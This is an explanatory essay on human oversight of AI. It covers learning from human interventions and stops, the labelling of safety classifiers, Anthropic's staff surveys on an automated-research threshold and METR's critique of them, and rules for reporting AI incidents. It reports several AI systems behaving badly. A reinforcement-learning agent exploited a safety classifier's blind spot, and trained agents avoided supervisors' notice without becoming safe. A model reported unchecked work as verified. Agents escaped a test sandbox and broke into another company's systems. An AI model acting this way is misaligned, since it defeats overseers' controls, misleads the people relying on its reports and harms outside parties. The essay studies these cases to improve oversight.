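*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reported an early test of this idea with agents learning to play three Atari games. The agents used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent normally has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid one, so the researchers had a person check its actions before they took effect. For about 4.5 hours, the person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, which supervised the agent for the next 12 to 24 hours.

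The Blocker gave each action a score and blocked those above a cutoff chosen by the researchers. They wanted no misses and were willing to accept false alarms, so they started with a very low cutoff, which blocks many harmless actions, and raised it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game. This method doesn't require estimating error rates or how harmful each kind of error is, but it leaves the miss rate unknown. In Pong, the training data contained only about 120 catastrophes. Even a classifier that caught 120 out of 120 in an independent test could plausibly have a true miss rate of 2.5%.

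In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. These catastrophes were easy to recognise. A catastrophe in Pong meant the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the normal game, and in Space Invaders it meant the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The researchers made up these rules, and two members of the team served as the overseers, so there was little room for disagreement about what to block. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. The two successes therefore show that a classifier can copy a simple, clear rule, but they are weak evidence of how well people recognise danger.

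The third game, Road Runner, was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, and there are many ways to lose one. Dying could also raise the agent's score, because a well-timed death let it repeat the first level and score more points than it could on the second. The first Blocker described in the paper kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger there, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent.

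Calculations about labelling errors usually assume that the classifier will be used on the same mix of states it was trained on. A learning agent breaks that assumption if the classifier's mistakes let it earn more reward. It tries many actions at random and repeats those that earn reward, so it is in effect searching for states the classifier gets wrong. A blind spot covering one state in a million can therefore matter as much as one covering a tenth of all states.

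After this failure, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes they had found in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent. At the lowest rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames, but few safety measures achieve a twentyfold improvement for 20 minutes' work. The corrected labels may not explain the whole improvement, because retraining can also change by chance which cases a classifier gets wrong, and the paper does not report how many labels were wrong. The researchers found mistakes partly by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the label, so, as with audits of test labels, they could have missed frames where both were wrong.

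When the researchers penalised catastrophic actions without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting, since an agent that avoids a mistake for long enough no longer gets reminders of how bad it is. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

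The method also takes more human time when danger is rare. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. If the agent had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

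### A warning level with a guarantee

Later work has tried to learn from fewer stops and to replace the trial-and-error cutoff with one that has a stated miss rate. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, did this for small drones. Conformal prediction is a way to set a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate, using only how past cases rank against one another. Their basic method has four steps:

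1. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe. The system saves the last state of each stopped flight.
2. For each saved state, the system measures the distance to the most similar of the other saved states.
3. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cutoff. N is the number of stopped flights and ε is the miss rate the user will accept.
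4. During a new flight, the system gives a warning whenever the current state is within the cutoff distance of any saved state.

With 25 stopped flights and an accepted miss rate of 20%, the cutoff is the 21st smallest distance. If the new flights take place under the same conditions as the old ones, the next state at which the person would say "stop" is equally likely to take any of 26 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the cutoff is at least 21 in 26, or 81%. The lowest miss rate the system can guarantee with 25 stops is 1 in 26, or about 4%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% would require 99 stops.

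The guarantee holds however badly the system measures similarity, because a poor measure causes more false alarms instead of more misses. A system that warned in every state would also satisfy the guarantee. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also used the flights that nobody stopped, so a state counts as suspicious only if it is closer to the dangerous examples than to the safe ones.

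In one test, a drone used its camera to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to get through. The team used part of this data to build warning systems, trying several methods of summarising the camera images, and tested the systems on the rest. Every method kept the average miss rate below the requested level, but some gave many more false alarms than others.

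A miss in this test is a flight that the researcher stopped and the system did not flag. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with one researcher, not dangers that the researcher overlooks. Suppose the researcher overlooks 30% of real dangers, and these look nothing like the ones they catch. A system with a 5% miss rate would then catch only about two thirds of real dangers (0.7 × 0.95), even though its guarantee was accurate. The system also learns when to warn from the researcher, so it will warn early if they stop flights well before a collision and late if they wait for a near miss.

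The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. In simulated flights around four obstacles, Feldman and colleagues varied how often the drone started on each side of the room, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. When all the training flights started on one side, the system missed more collisions as more test flights started on the other. When a quarter of the training flights started on the other side, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5% regardless of the mix of test flights. A warning system can therefore remain reliable when the frequency of each kind of failure changes, provided that its training data included every kind.

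Changing a robot's software to make it safer can also change where it gets into trouble. The original drone software collided with the obstacles in 52% of simulated flights. When the researchers forbade the drone to enter the suspicious region, which showed where the original software had got into trouble, it still collided in 32% of 50 flights, and the crashes now clustered around the corners of the obstacles. Collisions fell to 14% when the drone instead flew as before until its planned path triggered a warning, and then steered towards the path of an earlier safe flight.

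Feldman and colleagues also suggest a way to handle two people with different ideas of safety. Engineers can build a separate warning system from each person's stops and check how many of the other person's stops it catches. If both systems achieve the promised rate, the engineers can pool the data. If not, they can keep both systems and warn whenever either one would, though this causes more false alarms. This check is a more practical measure of agreement than kappa because it shows how many of one person's stops a system trained on the other's would miss.

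### Why people step in

Both schemes treat a stop as a judgment about the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision in more detail. They assume that a person compares what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if the improvement is worth the effort:

P(step in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

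Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability using the normal curve. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on how much they trust the robot. It also depends on the stakes. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter, and a person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. An intervention therefore reflects both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which the aviation method described earlier is meant to keep separate.

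The model also treats the decision not to step in as information, since it suggests that the robot was doing well enough. How much it suggests depends on the effort. Suppose that 10% of states are dangerous, and that taking over makes things better by one unit in a dangerous state and worse by one unit in a safe one:

| Effort of taking over (c) | Steps in when dangerous | Steps in when safe | Chance of danger if the person steps in | Chance of danger if the person does not |
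|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 93% | 9% |

When intervening is easy, a supervisor does it often, so the absence of an intervention is good evidence of safety. When intervening takes effort, an intervention almost certainly means danger, but its absence hardly changes the original 10% chance of danger. A system that labels every uninterrupted moment as safe will therefore learn much more from a supervisor with a finger on a stop button than from one who has to cross the room to reach it.

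To test the model, Korkmaz and Bıyık asked ten people to supervise a robot arm whose task was to fit a block through a hole. The participants took control about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. But the model uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may watch for a while before they act.

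A later study found evidence that they do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people with experience of controlling robots supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, such as picking up a can. The researchers rated each of the robot's actions by comparing it with the behaviour of software that had already learned the task well. The actions were of almost the same quality at the moment of a takeover as at other times, but the robot's recent progress had usually stalled or reversed before people took over.

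This result may partly reflect the study's design. The paper describes participants as intervening when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and they may have been told to do so. Stalled progress was also a weak predictor of individual interventions. A rule based on it identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse on both measures, at 45% and 11%.

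None of these supervisors was preventing an accident. A robot arm that keeps failing to grip a can is stuck but harmless, and a classifier trained on these takeovers would learn to recognise stuck robots. It might not recognise a robot moving smoothly and quickly towards a collision, because that robot would seem to be making good progress until it crashed. Engineers need to know what supervisors were trying to prevent before using their interventions as danger labels. A second button would help by letting supervisors record whether they stepped in because of danger or because they were tired of waiting.

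### Is the person's correction better?

A takeover also shows what the person would do instead, and some training methods assume that the person's action is correct. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in 15 minutes from takeovers alone. Their method assigns a high value to the person's action and a low value to the robot action it replaced, and treats robot actions that the person didn't override as acceptable.

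Teegavarapu and colleagues found that such corrections are often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's between 51.8% and 69.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control. These figures may understate how well people did, because the comparison software had its own way of doing each task. If it had learned to grasp an object from the left, a sensible approach from the right could score badly. The participants also had to steer the arm with a hand controller while watching it on a screen.

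People probably do better when the correction is simple. In one of Peng and colleagues' tasks, a person might suddenly step in front of the robot, and the right response is to stop. Almost anyone can do that, whereas guiding a gripper around a can takes skill. Noticing a problem and knowing how to fix it are separate abilities, so people may be reliable at stopping a robot even if they correct it poorly.

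Human reaction time is another problem for the assumption that uninterrupted actions are acceptable. The robots in the 15-minute study chose an action every 0.2 seconds. If a person takes 0.6 seconds to react to a danger, the robot takes three more actions before the person takes over, and these count as acceptable even though they led directly to the takeover.

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions instead. Their robot receives a bonus for actions taken during an intervention, which encourages it to explore the person's actions without requiring it to copy them. With a simple bonus, the robot can learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued, because reinforcement learning also gives credit to earlier actions that lead to a reward. The researchers prevent this by estimating value both with and without the bonus, and using only the estimate without it to judge earlier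 actions. On real robot tasks, the method raised success rates by 10 to 50% over the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort.

### Avoiding stops and avoiding danger

An emergency stop gives the machine even less information than a takeover, because the person does not show what it should have done. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines what a machine can learn from stops alone. In one of the paper's simulations, a supervisor stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid stops either by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground.

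They measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in task performance between the best and worst of the strategies that lead to the fewest possible stops. A supervisor who stops every departure from the ideal action leaves only one such strategy, so the gap is zero. If the supervisor reacts to only one kind of mistake, many strategies remain, some of which are useless.

A strategy can also avoid stops and still be dangerous if the supervisor is not watching for the right thing. In another version, the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement, and some of the trained landers crashed into the ground, which this supervisor had no rule against. A record without stops therefore can't show whether a trained machine has become safe or has learned to do things that its supervisor does not notice.

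Pronovost and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from software that already has some idea of the task, and penalising the lander for straying far from it. They then added known errors to the supervisor's stops. The table shows how often the trained lander succeeded:

| Supervisor's error | Trained only to avoid stops | Also kept close to earlier software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
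| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False stop in 90% of flights | 67% | 91% |
| False stop in 99% of flights | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

Most figures for the lander trained only to avoid stops are uncertain by about 15 to 25 percentage points either way, so only its large drops are meaningful. Missed stops did little harm to the lander that stayed close to earlier software. False stops did more harm when they were very frequent, because each one ends the flight before the lander can learn what would have come next.

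The tolerance of missed stops depends on how the researchers added the errors. They added them at random, so the supervisor had a new chance to notice the problem at every step. A supervisor who misses 90% of steps at random will still stop 88% of dangerous episodes that last 20 steps, but a person who does not recognise a particular danger will miss all 20 steps.

The supervisors in these experiments were also software. In most of the experiments, the supervisor stopped the machine when its current action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this kind of rule poorly describes when people intervene. In their comparison of six training methods, a simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking of the methods as four human supervisors did, but one that reacted to the quality of the current action did not.

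### New labels for borderline prompts

Text classifiers learn from labels that people give to finished prompts, so researchers can test the value of better judgments by replacing the labels and retraining. *Paved with True Intents* includes such a test. Its dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 borderline prompts, which an earlier set of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Six university students wrote a sentence about what the user of each prompt seemed to want, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers reduced these ratings to "safe" or "harmful".

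When two students labelled the same prompt, kappa was 0.55, which means they agreed about 78% of the time if somewhat more than half of the prompts were harmful. The students could set aside prompts that were nonsensical or too ambiguous, and the researchers removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for this reason. Agreement on the full set would probably have been lower.

The students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts, but two students also differed from each other on about 22%. Most of the disagreement with the original labels is therefore probably due to how hard these prompts are to judge, and only a small part to the original labels being worse. The clearest sign of a real problem with the original labels is in prompts written to disguise a harmful request. The students judged 18.7% of those prompts harmful where the original label was "safe", compared with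 7.0% of ordinary prompts.

The researchers then trained the same classifier on the same prompts, once with the original labels and once with the students'. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. Mean F1 rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students', and to 0.822 when the classifier also learned from the students' descriptions of what users wanted.

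A gain of 0.011 is small for a change to more than a quarter of the labels, and it could be chance. The paper gives no margin of error for this comparison, but the 95% interval for another of its classifiers extended about 0.012 either side. The true benefit could also be larger than measured, because the benchmarks contain faulty labels too. One benchmark comes from the same project as the original training labels, so a classifier that had learned that project's labeling patterns would have an advantage on it.

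The same study also shows that a fairly unreliable judge can be useful in training. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a classifier for correct labels and, in one version, also for accurate descriptions of the user's intent. A language model judged the accuracy of these descriptions. On a sample of 100, its decisions about which to reject differed from a human expert's 26% of the time, while two people disagreed 20% of the time. Adding the model's judgments to the reward still raised mean F1 from 0.818 to 0.836. The classifier received no reward for a description if its safety label was wrong, which limited the harm from mistaken judgments.

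## Company judgments that an AI model is near a dangerous capability

AI companies have to judge whether a whole model is dangerous, as well as whether its individual replies are. Several publish safety policies based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises extra safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold is a precursor, even if it has never come close to harming anyone.

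Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described in some detail how its staff make this judgment. At the start of February 2026, its policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company feared that such a model could speed up AI development until nobody had time to check the results for safety. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to protect it against theft and publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

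### When the tests stopped helping

Anthropic had relied on "rule-out" tests, made up of tasks that any researcher should manage. A model that fails them cannot replace a researcher. Once models pass, the tests are no longer informative, because a model could pass them and still be unable to do the parts of the job that no short test covers.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a task in which it sped up a piece of code 427-fold. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out. It still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided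 useful evidence and based its decision mainly on a survey of its own staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it instructions and memory). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, who know the model best but may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so this one included other staff.

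Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. If we count the last two groups together, two randomly chosen staff members would agree 54% of the time, compared with 47% if the 16 had split evenly. We cannot calculate kappa from these answers because the staff rated only one case.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with that response, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February accordingly stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research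 as "very low".

Anthropic had good reasons for its reading. Someone who doubts that a model can manage a week's work should not also expect it to replace a colleague. Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It might have reached the same conclusion from the original answers, since it expected a model past the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. But it had not set a number in advance, so nobody could check whether five out of 16 counted as "many".

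A wrong "no" would also have mattered less because Opus 4.6 was already under the security standard that the threshold required. Anthropic called its case for a "no" "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five people had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, that would justify leaving the person out of the count rather than counting them as a "no". METR proposed saying that 15 people put the chance below 50% after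 follow-up and one did not answer directly. It expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption, but recommended that readers use the original.

METR rated the survey's answer options as an equally significant issue. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at 1%. As with a safety classifier, a 50% threshold is too high if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, the threshold should be 5%, and the survey could not show whether anyone's estimate was above or below that. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

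The form's wording also leaned towards a "no". Its title named the safety level that a "yes" would trigger, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called these issues minor but thought it plausible that they influenced the answers. The form also specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding. The Risk Report left out the word "modest", so readers would have thought that staff had ruled out more than they had.

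METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only the worrying answers. Suppose that 20 out of 100 staff think a model meets the threshold and 80 do not, but a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Then 35 people will tick "yes", 20 of them by mistake. If the company talks to those 35 and corrects the mistakes, it will report 15, which is closer to the true figure of 20 than 35 was. One-sided follow-up can therefore be better than none, but it can only lower the count, because nobody contacts the five people who ticked "no" by mistake. Anthropic could have avoided this by also talking to the other 11 people it surveyed.

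The example assumes that the conversations correct mistakes without changing anyone's real opinion. METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its randomised trial, published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and the survey would have exaggerated the danger. The trial is a reason to distrust the survey answers whether they suggest danger or safety, but it used older models, and judging one's own speed is different from forecasting whether a model could replace a colleague.

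Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. A model could dramatically accelerate AI development without fully automating the work, for example by carrying out all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

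METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the Risk Report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which is a reason for caution about such reviews, but METR published its criticisms and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing.

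### From a survey to one officer's judgment

By April 2026, Anthropic had replaced the threshold. Under the new policy, a model crosses the line if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports another staff survey, which still asked about entry-level researchers:

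| First answer | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Likely (Opus 4.6) or a 50% chance (Mythos Preview) within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

This time Anthropic did not contact anyone afterwards. It wrote that the numbers would probably have fallen if it had, as they did for Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 numbers fell after Anthropic talked with only the people who had given worrying answers, so its prediction relies on the kind of one-sided follow-up it avoided this time.

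The share of worrying answers barely changed, going from 31% to 28%, although Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. Surveys this small could easily miss a rise of 25 percentage points. The staff may also have raised their standards as models improved, as people do when they compare each case with recent ones. In either case, the survey was a poor way to tell whether the company was getting closer to the threshold.

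Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The officer based this on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going; the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. To help convey it, the company published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after finishing a task, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a better measurement by luck. Such examples show that the model had weaknesses, but not how much it could speed up research despite them.

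The second part of the threshold was harder to rule out. Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI assistance, but it held its overall conclusion about automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model".

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, listed no staff survey among its evidence. Anthropic again relied on its experience of using the model, now supported by a search for mistakes in 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 (1.8%) it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. It told one user that a reporting tool was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the tool failed as soon as the user tried it.

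This is better evidence than a set of anecdotes, because it gives some idea of how often each problem occurs. But Anthropic published no comparable rate for people, and human engineers also make claims they have not checked. Claude did the first search for mistakes, so it may have missed those it does not recognise. Anthropic had other evidence too. The model's overall capabilities were in line with the expected trend, and unpublished internal measures showed no lasting doubling of the pace of research because of AI. Tests by METR also supported the conclusion.

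Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, covered Model 2, a more capable model for internal use only. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The newer Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though Anthropic considered it more capable overall, so the test either is noisy or measures something other than general ability. On Anthropic's broad index of capabilities, Model 2 was only about a month of normal progress ahead of the earlier models.

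Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That judgment depends on how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Estimates of how likely two aircraft were to collide have the same weakness.

### Other companies and outside experts

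OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set a different threshold for AI self-improvement from Anthropic's. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model could cross this threshold by being a good assistant but remain below Anthropic's because it could not do the job alone. The two companies could therefore reach different verdicts even if their staff agreed completely about what the model can do. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the evidence and the company's leaders decide.

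When the evidence is unclear, a company can also act as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did so in July 2025, when it applied its "High" safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that they were needed. Anthropic had taken the same approach to biological and chemical risks with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a safety margin in the tests, with "early warning" levels that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Both approaches lead to more false alarms but fewer misses, and both make it less important for staff to judge exactly where the threshold is.

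Outside experts already contribute to decisions about biological risk. More than a dozen of them tested Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that they "generally agreed" that it sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas. This description doesn't include a measure of how much they agreed before comparing notes. Measuring that would require several cases. For example, each expert could privately rate the same ten models, old and new.

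Consulting experts does not settle where a threshold should be. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise used Claude to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, reasoning that fewer errors would be enough to stop a real attempt. Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the result. A later model that averaged three errors would trigger a warning under the old threshold but not under the new one.

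Experts also interpret the same facts about automated research differently. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes how some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More information about how much staff use Claude would not necessarily bring the two groups closer to agreement.

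### What a larger survey would fix

Anthropic could survey many more people. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a study of how its staff use Claude. If none of 16 randomly chosen staff think that a model meets a threshold, up to 17% of all staff could still think so (at 95% confidence), but with 132 people this upper limit falls to about 2%. The original result for Opus 4.6, five out of 16, is compatible with 11% to 59% of staff. The same share of 132 people would narrow the range to between 24% and 39%. A larger sample would also include several people from each part of the company, which matters because some kinds of research may be much easier to automate than others.

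These figures describe only what the staff believe. A larger survey would average out individual slips, but not errors that the staff share.

A larger survey does not fix an unclear threshold. If half the staff think that "replace a researcher" includes setting priorities and half do not, the survey will average the answers to two different questions. Written policies can have the same problem. Anthropic admitted in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people trying to make new biological weapons, and said that it would probably revise the wording. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the August report narrowed this threshold to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but thinks they should need a much stronger reason when a model is about to break it.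 A company could make the question clearer by giving staff a list of projects that entry-level researchers completed in the past few months and asking which of them the model could have done.

Poor calibration is easier to detect here than in most judgments of danger, because the company can check a three-month forecast once the three months are over. Staff would have to give percentages, and someone would have to try seriously to build the replacement, since a model that nobody tested might have succeeded. Over several releases, the company could learn whether events its staff consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, but the result for any single release would come too late to help with that release.

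Surveying more people makes the effect of slanted wording measurable but doesn't remove it, because everyone reads the same form. To measure it, Anthropic could give a neutral version of the form to a random half of the staff it surveys. With eight people in each half, the wording would have to change the share of worrying answers by around 45 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, compared with about 16 points with 66 people in each half.

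The respondents also share an employer with an interest in the answer. This need not always bias them towards "no", since some may overrate a model they are proud of building, and others may have joined the company because they worry about AI. But a "yes" can mean more work and a delayed release, and the company chooses the question, the respondents and how to summarise the answers. The FAA faced a similar conflict when the office responsible for reducing severe runway incursions also rated their severity. Anonymous answers would protect staff from pressure, and publishing a cutoff before the survey would limit the company's freedom to interpret the result. Outside reviewers are more independent but depend on the company for access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that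 it did not.

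## Deciding which AI events count as reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. A California official said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the European authorities. Most of this difference comes from the rules, not from disagreement about how serious the event was.

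### Harm that happened and harm that might have

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published definitions of an AI "incident" and an AI "hazard" in 2024 so that countries could describe events in the same terms. These definitions do not oblige anyone to report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

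Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, added a fourth set of terms in October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

| Term | What makes an event count | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD "incident" | It leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
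| OECD "hazard" | It "could plausibly lead to" an incident | No, someone judges potential harm |
| EU "serious incident" | It leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, except that a breach of rights law is enough by itself |
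| California, three categories | Death or bodily injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; or harm from a catastrophic risk that came true | Yes |
| California, fourth category | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No, someone judges potential harm |
| US agencies' "control incident" | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls | No, someone judges the agent's conduct |
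| US agencies' "near-miss" | No control incident occurred, but there was a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one | No, someone judges what could have followed |

The EU definition requires actual harm, which excludes most near misses, but somebody still has to judge what is "serious" and how indirect a cause can be. California's legislators also considered requiring actual harm. An analysis by the State Assembly lists, among the changes to the bill, narrowing some categories to events that "actually result in harm".

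The US agencies use "near-miss" in an unusual way, to mean an event in which an agent almost got past its controls. Under their guidance, a control incident doesn't require any harm, so an event that most people would call a near miss can be a full incident.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The breach easily fits the agencies' definition of a control incident, because the agents defeated the measures meant to keep them off the internet. Under the OECD's definitions, it was at least a hazard, and it was an incident if unauthorised access to a company's systems counts as harm to property or a violation of legal rights.

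California's three categories that require harm are easy to rule out if nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, quotes Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, who told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". It also reports that a spokesperson for the office later said the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

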